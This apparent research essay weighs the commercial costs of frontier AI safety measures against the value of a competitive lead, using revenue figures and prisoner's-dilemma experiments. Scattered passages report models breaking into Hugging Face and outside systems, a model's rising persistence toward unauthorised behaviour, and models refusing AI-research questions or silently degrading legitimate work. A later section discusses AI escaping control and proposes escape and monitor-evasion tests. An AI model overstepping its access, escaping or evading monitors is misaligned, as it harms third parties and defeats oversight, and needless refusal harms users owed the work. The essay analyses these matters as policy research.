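A low average refusal rate can hide a high one for some customers. If biologists sent 1 per cent of all requests and received every refusal, a filter that blocked 0.05 per cent of traffic would block 5 per cent of theirs. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a reply in which Amodei wrote that missing very few dangerous requests means blocking many harmless ones, and that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are. He also wrote that some competitors "sell against us by touting their more permissive bio capabilities". He gave no figure for lost sales, but this is a clear example of exposure, since a biologist who finds the filter annoying can take the work to a company with a looser one.

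Other complaints are harder to attribute to safety. Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* described founders and researchers turning to cheaper models in July 2026. Some people objected to changes in how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, and to a powerful model that would not answer questions about AI research. But the founders' main complaint was that Anthropic had launched products that competed with theirs.

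Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth then slowed from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists the data-retention problem as one of several causes, along with some unpopular models and an impressive one from OpenAI. He gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, so each percentage point of growth was worth about $116 million. If safeguards caused even a tenth of the slowdown, they cost Anthropic about $1.16 billion in revenue that quarter, but nobody appears to have separated their effect from that of the other causes.

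Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even through third countries. In a public statement in February 2026, Amodei said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue. He did not explain the calculation, but it is one of the few figures any developer has given for the cost of a refusal.

### OpenAI's two pauses

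In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had also halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. A significant number of those jobs were still waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a figure.

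The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models, according to OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent in completing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

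OpenAI has not said how much revenue or how many users it lost because of either pause. It did not obviously lose ground to Anthropic, its closest rival at the time, which Mowshowitz thought had struggled in the third quarter. But that quarter is too early to show much, because Altman had said in August that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI's revenue had reportedly levelled off by the autumn, but this is hard to attribute to caution because the company had also cut prices fivefold in July.

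OpenAI made at least the first pause alone, or nearly alone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI with Meta in its headline, and Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Two weeks is a short test, though, and not all of the expense came from being careful. OpenAI was repairing research systems that had already let its models out. A developer that had spent more on containment beforehand might have avoided part of the delay, so some of the expense came from earlier neglect.

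### The model Anthropic held back

Anthropic had models of its most capable class, Mythos, in February 2026, but offered them only to selected partners for work on cyberdefence. It released one to the public, Fable 5, on 9 June. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Fable 5 was a valuable product, with a success rate of 16.1 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The best model of October 2025 scored 2.5 per cent.

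Anthropic does not appear to have estimated the sales it lost to the delay. Particle News reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June. Nearly all of that growth came without a Mythos-class model on general sale, though revenue might have grown faster with one. The quarterly figures imply that Anthropic took in roughly $11 billion between the start of February and the release, so if a general launch in February had raised sales by 10 per cent, the delay cost about $1.1 billion in sales.

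That figure would be too high if the company could not serve the extra demand. Particle News also reports that customers had already strained its supply of computing power. A company with no spare chips can sell more of a new model only by selling less of an old one, so it gains only the difference in price.

The launch also doesn't allow a clean comparison of revenue before and after. jdinkla (2026), in *Week of 2026-06-14*, reports that within four days professional users were complaining that Fable 5 silently degraded legitimate work, and the US government had ordered a partial shutdown of the release. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*, the Commerce Department had restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer until the department relented. Revenue lost during the shutdown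 was a cost of government action, so it should not count towards what Anthropic paid for its own caution in the spring.

### A refusal and a rival's contract

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. By early 2026 the department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, which Marcus's *There are no heroes in commercial AI* describes as mass surveillance of American citizens and the use of unreliable AI on military targets without a human in the loop. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the department moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can deter military contractors from using its products. That same night OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the department's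 classified network.

The direct loss was small. Government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit. The company earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and even the full $200 million would have been about 1.2 per cent of that.

The possible indirect loss was much larger, because other customers might leave to stay on good terms with the government. In a March court filing, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. Anthropic was suing to overturn those actions, so it had a strong incentive to stress the harm. Such losses may have occurred, but they were not crippling, since revenue for the half-year was more than 13 times what it had been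 a year earlier. In its autumn prospectus, the company still warned that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the events of February, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

It is unclear how much of this business went to OpenAI, because OpenAI does not seem to have published the value of its agreement and Marcus writes that the department kept using Claude after the quarrel. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. If those terms were as strict as Anthropic's, OpenAI gained because it had a better relationship with the department, not because it was less careful.

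Anthropic's bargaining position depended on its rivals, whatever OpenAI's terms were. The department could drop one supplier because three others had agreements of the same size. If all four had refused the same two uses, it would have had to accept the restriction or do without their frontier models.

### Amodei's list and Calvin's

Amodei's account of the filters and the Mythos delay comes from an exchange with Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode. After a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked, Calvin listed nine things that made him doubt the company's commitment to safety. Amodei answered with a list of choices from the past year that he called commercially costly, and argued that they far outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

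Four of Calvin's items are about speed: an in-house chip team, $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, and Claude leading 26 per cent of development tasks. Two are about looser commitments, in the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy and in a separate compliance framework that sets no binding rules for models Anthropic uses internally. The other three are a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law.

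In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that the first four were ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, defended the looser commitments as necessary flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. His own list includes the biological filters, the Mythos delay, the clash with the Defense Department, the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and support for California's SB 53, export controls on chips and a government power to block models.

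The political items on Amodei's list are weaker evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts exposure than the filters, the delay and the refused sales. Lobbying for a law may lose Anthropic goodwill with the administration or its chip suppliers, but the law would bind its rivals too, whereas the other measures leave Anthropic more careful than everyone else. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make them in several cases.

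Calvin's list is consistent with all of this, because a company can make real sacrifices for safety while spending far more to stay in front. Of Amodei's sacrifices, only the lost Chinese sales have a published sum, and it is hundreds of times smaller than the computing deals on Calvin's list. The comparison is crude, because it sets lost revenue against several years of spending, but it suggests that Anthropic has so far accepted exposure mainly where it could do so and stay at the front of the race.

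### What caution earns

A developer may recover some of what it spends on safety. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, but Wang and Soni note that the prospectus also describes the returns on safety spending as unclear.

Businesses that worry about security are the most likely to pay for safety. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, told Fortune (2026) that sharing Mythos with a small group of defenders "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". This is an informed opinion about what buyers like, and he did not measure purchases. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of customers' spending on the developer platform Vercel, although cheaper open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August. Those customers could be paying more because they trust Anthropic,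 but it could equally be because Claude writes better code.

The public rewarded Anthropic at least once. The day after its break with the Defense Department, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store. But downloads of a free app bring in little money on their own, and people may have been reacting more to the quarrel with Trump than to the two uses Anthropic refused.

The main evidence that safety helps recruitment is Amodei's recollection that candidates joined because of particular safety practices. The benefit of avoiding incidents is easier to believe, because one breach disrupted OpenAI's research for weeks. Anthropic carried on in August, citing a 186-page risk report, but its models had also broken into outside systems, so the comparison is not clear evidence that more careful companies avoid trouble.

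### The part of the cost that rivals cause

Let *k* be the net cost of safety to a developer whatever its rivals do, and let *m* be the further loss that arises only because the rivals spend less. Exposure is then *k* + *m*. If the rivals start to invest too, *m* disappears but *k* remains. In the worked example exposure is 2, so if *k* were 0.5, matching investment by rivals would remove three quarters of the loss. If *k* were negative, safety would earn more than it costs apart from *m*, so *m* would be the only reason not to invest.

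| Cost | Best available figure | If rivals did the same |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | About 0.9% more computing | The cost remains, but all can charge for it |
| Monitoring agents | About 20% of the computing monitored | The cost remains, but nobody falls behind because of it |
| Safety research | 6% of research computing, in one week at one company | The cost remains, and shared results could lower it |
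| Refused customers | 0.05% of traffic flagged; lost sales unknown | Some buy less, but none can switch to a looser filter |
| Sales refused to Chinese-linked firms | Several hundred million dollars | The sales are still lost |
| Government contract | Up to $200 million | The government may have to accept the terms |
| Delayed training or release | Two weeks, 11 days and about four months; money unknown | Sales come later, but no rival gets ahead |

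The measured costs are mostly *k*, and for filters they are now small. Most of the unmeasured costs are *m*, and Anthropic has warned investors about these. Yeni Şafak reports that the company's prospectus said its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. Companies write such warnings broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one identifies a risk but doesn't indicate its size.

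A single expense can add to both parts. OpenAI pays the same amount for the computing it uses for monitoring whether or not other developers monitor. But it can't use that computing for training, which hurts its competitive position only if rivals train without the same burden.

The cost of delay is the largest unknown. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. A six-month delay would not necessarily cost that share of revenue, because most of those customers would keep buying the older model unless a rival offered something better. So most of the loss from a long delay is probably *m*, whose size depends on what a lead is worth.

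Long contracts make a lone delay more expensive. Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, however much it sells. A pause in training would not reduce that bill, though the company could use the idle chips to serve customers. By Mowshowitz's count, it has $131 billion in hand, nearly eight times its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic could therefore survive an expensive pause, but it might not win back the customers it lost.

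### What would settle it

Separating *k* from *m* requires comparing how customers behave when one developer tightens a safeguard with how they behave when all do. Suppose Anthropic tightens its biological filter alone, and biologists' spending then falls by 8 per cent relative to that of physicists, whom the filter rarely affects. If rivals later adopt equally strict filters and the gap shrinks to 3 per cent, the filter itself would account for that 3 per cent in lost sales, and rivals' looser filters for the other 5. Developers already hold the billing records for half of this comparison. Platforms such as Vercel, which sell access to several companies' models, can see where the customers went.

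To estimate what a pause costs, an outsider would need to see the training and release schedule as it stood before the pause. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could keep a copy. Sales teams could record why they lost each large contract, with refusals, data retention, price and quality as separate reasons. If developers all accounted for their safety budgets in the same way, including staff as well as computing and using the same rule for work that serves two purposes, the figures would show whether Anthropic's 6 per cent is high or low for the industry.

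Even with all of these records, the cost to a developer of pausing alone for a long time would still be a guess, because the longest pauses so far lasted about two weeks, which gave customers little time to leave.

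## What a developer gains by getting ahead

Exposure and advantage both depend on how much a lead is worth. A long delay hurts a developer mainly because a rival may get ahead, and cutting corners is tempting mainly because it gives the developer a chance to take the lead. If customers go back to a rival as soon as it catches up, a developer that skips three months of testing gains little more than three months of extra sales. It gains far more if a short lead becomes permanent.

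### How a temporary lead could last

Suppose, as an invented example, that a better model brings in an extra $100 million a month for three months, or $300 million in total, until a rival matches it. If 5 per cent of the remaining new customers then leave each month, they pay another $1.9 billion before they are gone, which makes the lead worth $2.2 billion. If half leave each month, they pay only another $100 million, and the lead is worth $400 million.

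A leading developer can also stay ahead in ways that don't depend on retaining customers. Askell and colleagues mention patents and secrecy, which keep a product superior for longer, and note that a large early entrant can spread its research costs over more products. A leader can also secure chips and researchers before they run short, and spend its extra revenue on training the next model.

Chips are scarce, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to process them. The shortage favours developers that signed contracts early, but it also limits what a leader can gain, because customers it can't serve will go to the runner-up. Nobody appears to have measured how many researchers change employers when the leading model changes.

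A developer can spend extra revenue on computing power, but a modest increase in computing power adds little to its lead. According to ChinaTalk, the think tank IFP estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and that this should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three and a quarter months. A leader that spent its extra revenue on 10 per cent more chips would gain about two weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which would make the gain two to four weeks.

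Chinese companies also show how far a developer can get with little revenue. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Yet their best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier.

### How long leads last

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. Google took the top score in March 2025, and the lead changed four times after that, based on the public release dates in Epoch AI's data, which run to 1 September 2026.

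| Holder of the top score | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | still held on 1 September | at least 84 |

OpenAI stayed on top for so long because it released four record-setting models in each stretch. A single model's lead lasts only until a rival's model scores as high. Rivals have matched ten of the eleven models that set records in this period, after between 16 and 216 days, with a median of about 100. Skipping three months of tests could therefore produce a lead about as long as a typical one, and a rival's next release could end it.

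These figures are less precise than they look. Anthropic's Fable 5 took the top score by 0.8 points, which is about three weeks' progress at the frontier's usual pace and well within the margin of error. The 216-day wait would have been 84 days if xAI's Grok 4 had scored 0.15 points higher. Release dates also don't show leads inside companies. Anthropic, for example, held back models of Fable 5's class for four months.

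### Revenue has not followed the top score

Anthropic's sales took off before it had the top-scoring model, which suggests that the best model doesn't necessarily win the market. Its annualised revenue more than tripled between February and the start of June 2026, while OpenAI held the top score. Anthropic then moved ahead, and its growth slowed sharply.

The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove that leads are worthless. The US government forced Fable 5 off the market soon after its launch, and Anthropic was short of chips. Epoch AI's score also covers many abilities, while a business may pay for only one, such as writing code. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that a race to build the biggest models is the best sales pitch.

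The longer trend also fits poorly with the idea that the leading developer wins the market. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, even though OpenAI had held the top score for most of the previous year. Todd's figures leave out Google's Gemini, and Google's two spells at the top were too short to show an effect on sales anyway. There seems to be no consistent public record of the three companies' market shares.

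Most of Anthropic's recent revenue came from models less than six months old, which suggests that customers move to newer models quickly. A developer level with its rivals may therefore lose a lot by falling half a year behind, though it may gain little by getting a few weeks ahead. If so, the commercial part of advantage is smaller than that of exposure, and developers' situation is closer to a stag hunt than their talk of a race implies.

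### What followers gain by copying

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In Epoch AI's data, the top score then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. The advance more than doubled the pace of progress, yet it stayed exclusive to OpenAI for less than six months. By the end of February 2025, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all had reasoning models of their own.

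Followers can also get the results of expensive training cheaply. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can skip some of this through distillation. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. ChinaTalk reports that suppliers often sell training datasets and practice tasks for far less a few months after the leaders buy them.

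Copying a leading model through distillation has limits. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 documents, says that distillation can preserve selected skills but can't reproduce the model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays a Chinese report that he thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake anyone. Another report said his motive was to avoid angering the White House.

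Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how long a capability stays scarce. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that open models took until July 2024 to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in 2023. DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, only about seven months after GPT-4o's release. The table gives later estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and, for the August figure, from a British government institute's analysis reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

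| Published | What the test measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The rows suggest that a developer has roughly three to seven months to charge for a new capability before customers can get something similar from an open model. They don't show that the gap has doubled, because they measure different things.

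The revenue Anthropic risks to discourage copying gives a rough idea of how much it values its lead. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, and might cost the company 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. At the third-quarter revenue rate, that is $3.4 billion to $4.7 billion a year. A company that knowingly accepted such a loss would presumably expect a benefit worth at least as much. The benefit need not be commercial, since Anthropic's stated reason is national security, and it fears near-frontier models without guardrails.

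### If American developers slowed down

What American developers would lose by slowing down depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In December 2026, ChinaTalk put the gap at six to seven months and estimated that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work.

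The larger figure is based on IFP's estimate of a 13-month lead from computing power. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments, IFP estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the seven-month gap that Epoch AI observes. Adding the 6.5 months from distillation to the observed gap gives 13 to 14 months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, also estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times, though the gap in that report is three to six months.

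ChinaTalk suspects that release dates understate the American lead by about two months, because American developers hold their best models back for longer. With that correction, the numbers fit less well. If the true gap is nine months and following is worth 6.5 months, the gap without following would be 15.5 months, not 13. Either computing power matters more than IFP assumes, or following is worth only about four months.

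In ChinaTalk's example of a six-month hold on new American models, the effect on the gap between public American and Chinese models depends on how much Chinese developers rely on copying. If they didn't rely on American releases at all, the gap would shrink from seven months to one. If having less new material to learn from set them back three months, the gap would be four months, and if it set them back the full six, the gap would stay at seven.

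Delaying releases could not shorten American companies' lead in finished models, and could lengthen it by as much as it slowed Chinese developers. The American companies would keep developing at the same speed, which is why ChinaTalk does not count delayed releases as a true slowdown. A company worried about what its models did inside its own data centres would be no safer for delaying their release.

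Limits on inputs, such as computing power or the use of AI in research, slow the leader's own progress. Followers can still study each new American model as soon as it comes out, so the lead shrinks. By IFP's figures, halving American computing power would cut the lead it produces from 13 months to 9.75. If Chinese developers still recovered half of that lead, the actual gap would fall by about a quarter, from 6.5 months to about 4.9.

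A six-month hold would probably set followers back by less than six months. An old model remains useful to a developer that hasn't caught up with it. Stolen secrets and research ideas can reach followers before a model is released. Companies can hide their models' reasoning but not the edits and commands of a coding agent running on a customer's machine, so Chinese developers can keep learning from those. A delay would therefore shrink the American lead by more than the example implies.

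If the crackdown on distillation works, Chinese developers will fall further behind now, but they will also depend less on American releases, so a later American delay would slow them less. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the crackdown and tighter chip rules could widen the gap, currently three to six months, to as much as nine. American companies would then have a larger lead to give up, but each month of delay would use up more of it than it would now.

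None of this helps much against another American company. Anthropic had models of Fable 5's class in February, two months before OpenAI released the model that Fable 5 overtook, so Anthropic can't have reached that level by copying OpenAI's model.

### When AI speeds up its own development

Copying makes a developer's lead temporary, but the lead could grow if AI helps build better AI. METR studied this inside Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Its main conclusion, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

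The best public evidence is Anthropic's benchmark scores, which have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that training computing power had not simply begun to grow faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI but called that figure very uncertain. People remained in charge and used AI mainly as an assistant.

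METR warned that the benchmarks may exaggerate progress because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It gave little weight to staff estimates that AI made them 12 times as productive. It saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had changed its mind about this several times during the study. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main conclusion properly.

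When AI progress speeds up, a lead of the same length is worth more. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every year and a follower stays six months behind. Measured in progress at today's pace, the follower is about five months behind now, ten months behind in a year, and 20 months behind in two years. By then, the leader's model can do many more things that the follower's can't. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in months. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

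When a leader speeds up and its follower doesn't, the lead grows. If the leader moves at twice the follower's pace, each year adds another year to the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current level, so a three-month lead becomes 15 months after one year. Askell and colleagues expected gaps to widen like this if development became extremely fast, and cited research finding that races with no fixed end tend to leave one company dominant. They also noted that a leader far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed. Self-reinforcing progress would therefore make developers more tempted to seek a lead, but might make the winner more careful afterwards.

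A leader can keep the gain to itself only if rivals can't get the same help. Rivals can't learn from a model that the leader uses only internally, and METR's estimate relied partly on models that Anthropic had not released. But rivals have their own models, and METR did not say in its assessment how much those models were speeding up rivals' research. Anthropic evidently thinks its methods could spread. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that publishing the redacted material risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Reasoning models also sped up progress, and everyone had them within six months.

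The two effects work in opposite directions, but both can be real because they apply to different rivals. If all American companies slow down, they lose less ground to Chinese developers than it seems, provided those developers rely on their work. But a single American company that pauses while its American rivals keep getting faster loses more ground to them than it seems.

### A win that nobody controls

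All the estimates so far assume that the winner can use what it wins. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier. The essay warns that AI could escape human control, but treats the same systems as obedient weapons when it discusses a Chinese lead. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, armies and alliances.

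Suppose two developers are evenly matched, and winning is worth 1 if the winner keeps control of its system and 0 otherwise. A careful winner keeps control 95 per cent of the time. If only one developer is careless, it wins 70 per cent of the time. How much it gains by cutting corners then depends on how often a careless winner keeps control.

| A careless winner keeps control | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Advantage | Exposure |
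|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.475 | 0.285 | 0.630 | 0.450 | 0.155 | 0.165 |
| 60% of the time | 0.475 | 0.285 | 0.420 | 0.300 | −0.055 | 0.015 |
| 50% of the time | 0.475 | 0.285 | 0.350 | 0.250 | −0.125 | −0.035 |

If the true figure is 60 per cent but both developers believe it is 90, they think they are in a prisoner's dilemma when they are in a stag hunt. At the true figure, being careful is the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more than about 21 per cent likely to be careful too. The gain they expect from defecting then rests on a mistaken belief, which good evidence about control would correct without a fine or a treaty. The figures also leave out any value a developer places on a careful rival's success, which would make cutting corners look even worse.

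This argument is strong for the last model in a race but weak for earlier ones. A company that rushed out a coding assistant in 2026 could keep the revenue even if nobody knew how to control a much more powerful system. It might also plan to hurry now and use its lead to work on safety later, as Scott Alexander recommends. The argument shows that this plan fails if the company never slows down, but it doesn't show that the company gained nothing by hurrying early.

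Companies also have an interest in believing that a lead is valuable, though this motive to exaggerate doesn't show how much a lead is actually worth. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race with China, which has helped technology companies resist regulation, rests partly on misunderstandings of Chinese priorities. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a lag of one or two years in models and trying to win in applications such as robots and drones. If that is right, a few months' lead in models may be worth less to a country than its leaders assume.

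### How to tell which view is right

The crackdown on distillation is a better test of whether followers depend on the leader than Anthropic's delay in releasing Fable 5, because OpenAI kept releasing record-setting models during the delay and Chinese developers could learn from those. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* gives two forecasts for when China will have a model as good as Claude Mythos: a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI said before the end of 2026, and an American think tank said February 2027. If Chinese developers meet those dates with far less distilled data, they depended on it less than IFP thinks. If they miss them, the tighter chip rules will be as plausible an explanation as the crackdown, unless developers with enough chips miss them too.

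Anyone judging the result should also choose the starting point beforehand. If a Chinese model matched Fable 5 in February 2027, it would do so eight months after Fable 5's release but a year after Anthropic first had a model of that class.

Embedded evaluators could test whether progress compounds only for the leader by recording when each company finishes a model, not just when it releases it, and how long a rival takes to finish one as good. That interval should grow with each generation if AI mainly helps whoever is ahead, and stay near its current length or shrink if AI is speeding up everyone's research.

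The claim that an unsafe win is worthless is the hardest to test, because the decisive test would be too dangerous to run. Developers could still give two copies of a model different amounts of safety work and compare how often each escapes a test environment or evades its monitors. If the copy with less safety work did so only slightly more often, developers would be tempted to cut corners. If it did so far more often, and the difference grew with capability, a developer that cut corners to win would be overestimating the value of winning.

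## Whether rivals reciprocate

Exposure and advantage can explain what developers do only if developers respond to them. To test whether people respond, economists have changed the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma and counted how many players cooperate. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on AI companies. But since 2023 developers have publicly adopted safety measures, and their rivals have copied some, partly copied others and ignored the rest.

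### People who play once

Many people cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma even though defecting would always earn them more. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) found cooperation rates between 28 and 77 per cent, depending on the payoffs and on who was playing.

Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation in PD Games*, varied exposure and advantage separately, calling them "fear" and "greed". The payoffs for mutual cooperation (*a*) and mutual defection (*d*) were the same in all four games, while the payoffs for cooperating alone (*b*) and defecting alone (*c*) were each either high or low. Both exposure and advantage helped to predict who cooperated, and advantage had the larger effect. People who had earlier coordinated successfully with a partner in a different game also cooperated more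 in the prisoner's dilemmas, especially if they had played that earlier game with the same partner throughout.

Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, used far more data and reached the opposite conclusion about one-shot games. She combined results from 96 prisoner's dilemmas played by more than 3,500 people, measuring exposure as a share of *d* and advantage as a share of *c*. Exposure best explained the differences in cooperation between one-shot games, and advantage best explained them in games with a fixed number of rounds. In her estimates for one-shot games, a rise in the exposure index from 0.5 to 0.9 goes with a fall in cooperation of about 10 percentage points, while the same rise in the advantage index goes with almost no change.

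In LSE Business Review, Mengel illustrates this with the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants each choose to split a jackpot or steal it. If one steals, the other gets nothing whether they split or steal, so exposure is zero. The advantage of stealing from someone who splits is half the jackpot, yet contestants split surprisingly often. She concludes that policymakers will probably achieve more by making cooperation less risky than by making defection less tempting.

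That advice depends on which games count as prisoner's dilemmas. Besides the usual ordering of payoffs, many researchers require that mutual cooperation produce the largest total payoff. Only 36 of Mengel's 73 one-shot games meet both conditions. When Gächter and colleagues repeated her analysis on those 36, the estimated effect of exposure shrank by more than four fifths and was no longer statistically significant. But with so few games, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out her original figure.

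They then ran their own experiments, with eight games in which each index was either low or high. A group of 162 students at Nottingham and another of 160 online workers played all eight, without learning any results until the end. Another 1,609 online workers played just one game each. The table compares the average cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| Change in the game | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
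|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure index rises from 0.55 to 0.90 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Advantage index rises from 0.17 to 0.38 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| Gain from mutual cooperation rises from 20% to 60% of *a* | +10 | +5 | +8 |

Exposure had no significant effect in any group. Advantage affected only people who played several games and could compare them. A developer's position is probably closer to that of these players, because it also sees its payoffs change from one model to the next. The most consistent result was that people cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection. Part of that effect could come from exposure in money terms, because *d* − *b* was half as large in the games with the larger gain. But changing *b* alone had little effect, so exposure is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

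In *Redistributive Inequality in Cooperation Dilemmas*, Mantilla (2012) found that raising exposure reduced cooperation considerably more than raising advantage, even when players faced the same opponent throughout. The 204 students, in Bogotá, played 30 rounds each, and most divided their rounds between three games: an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, one with higher exposure (500 pesos instead of 100), and one with higher advantage.

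These experiments don't establish which of the two quantities matters more. They better support a different way to encourage cooperation, which is to widen the gap between *a* and *d*, for instance by showing developers that a careless race is worse for all of them than they thought.

### People who keep meeting

The evidence on repeated games is stronger because many experiments have used the same basic design. Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers on 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. After each round, the game continued between the same two players with a fixed probability, which has the same role as the patience δ. When a game ended, each player started another, usually with someone new.

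The review divides exposure and advantage by *a* − *d*, which makes both 0.5 in the worked example (*a* = 6, *b* = 0, *c* = 8, *d* = 2). These payoffs happen to match those in one of the earliest experiments of this kind, from 1978. Its statistical model predicts the following rates of cooperation in the first round.

| Chance of another round | A player's first game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
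|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

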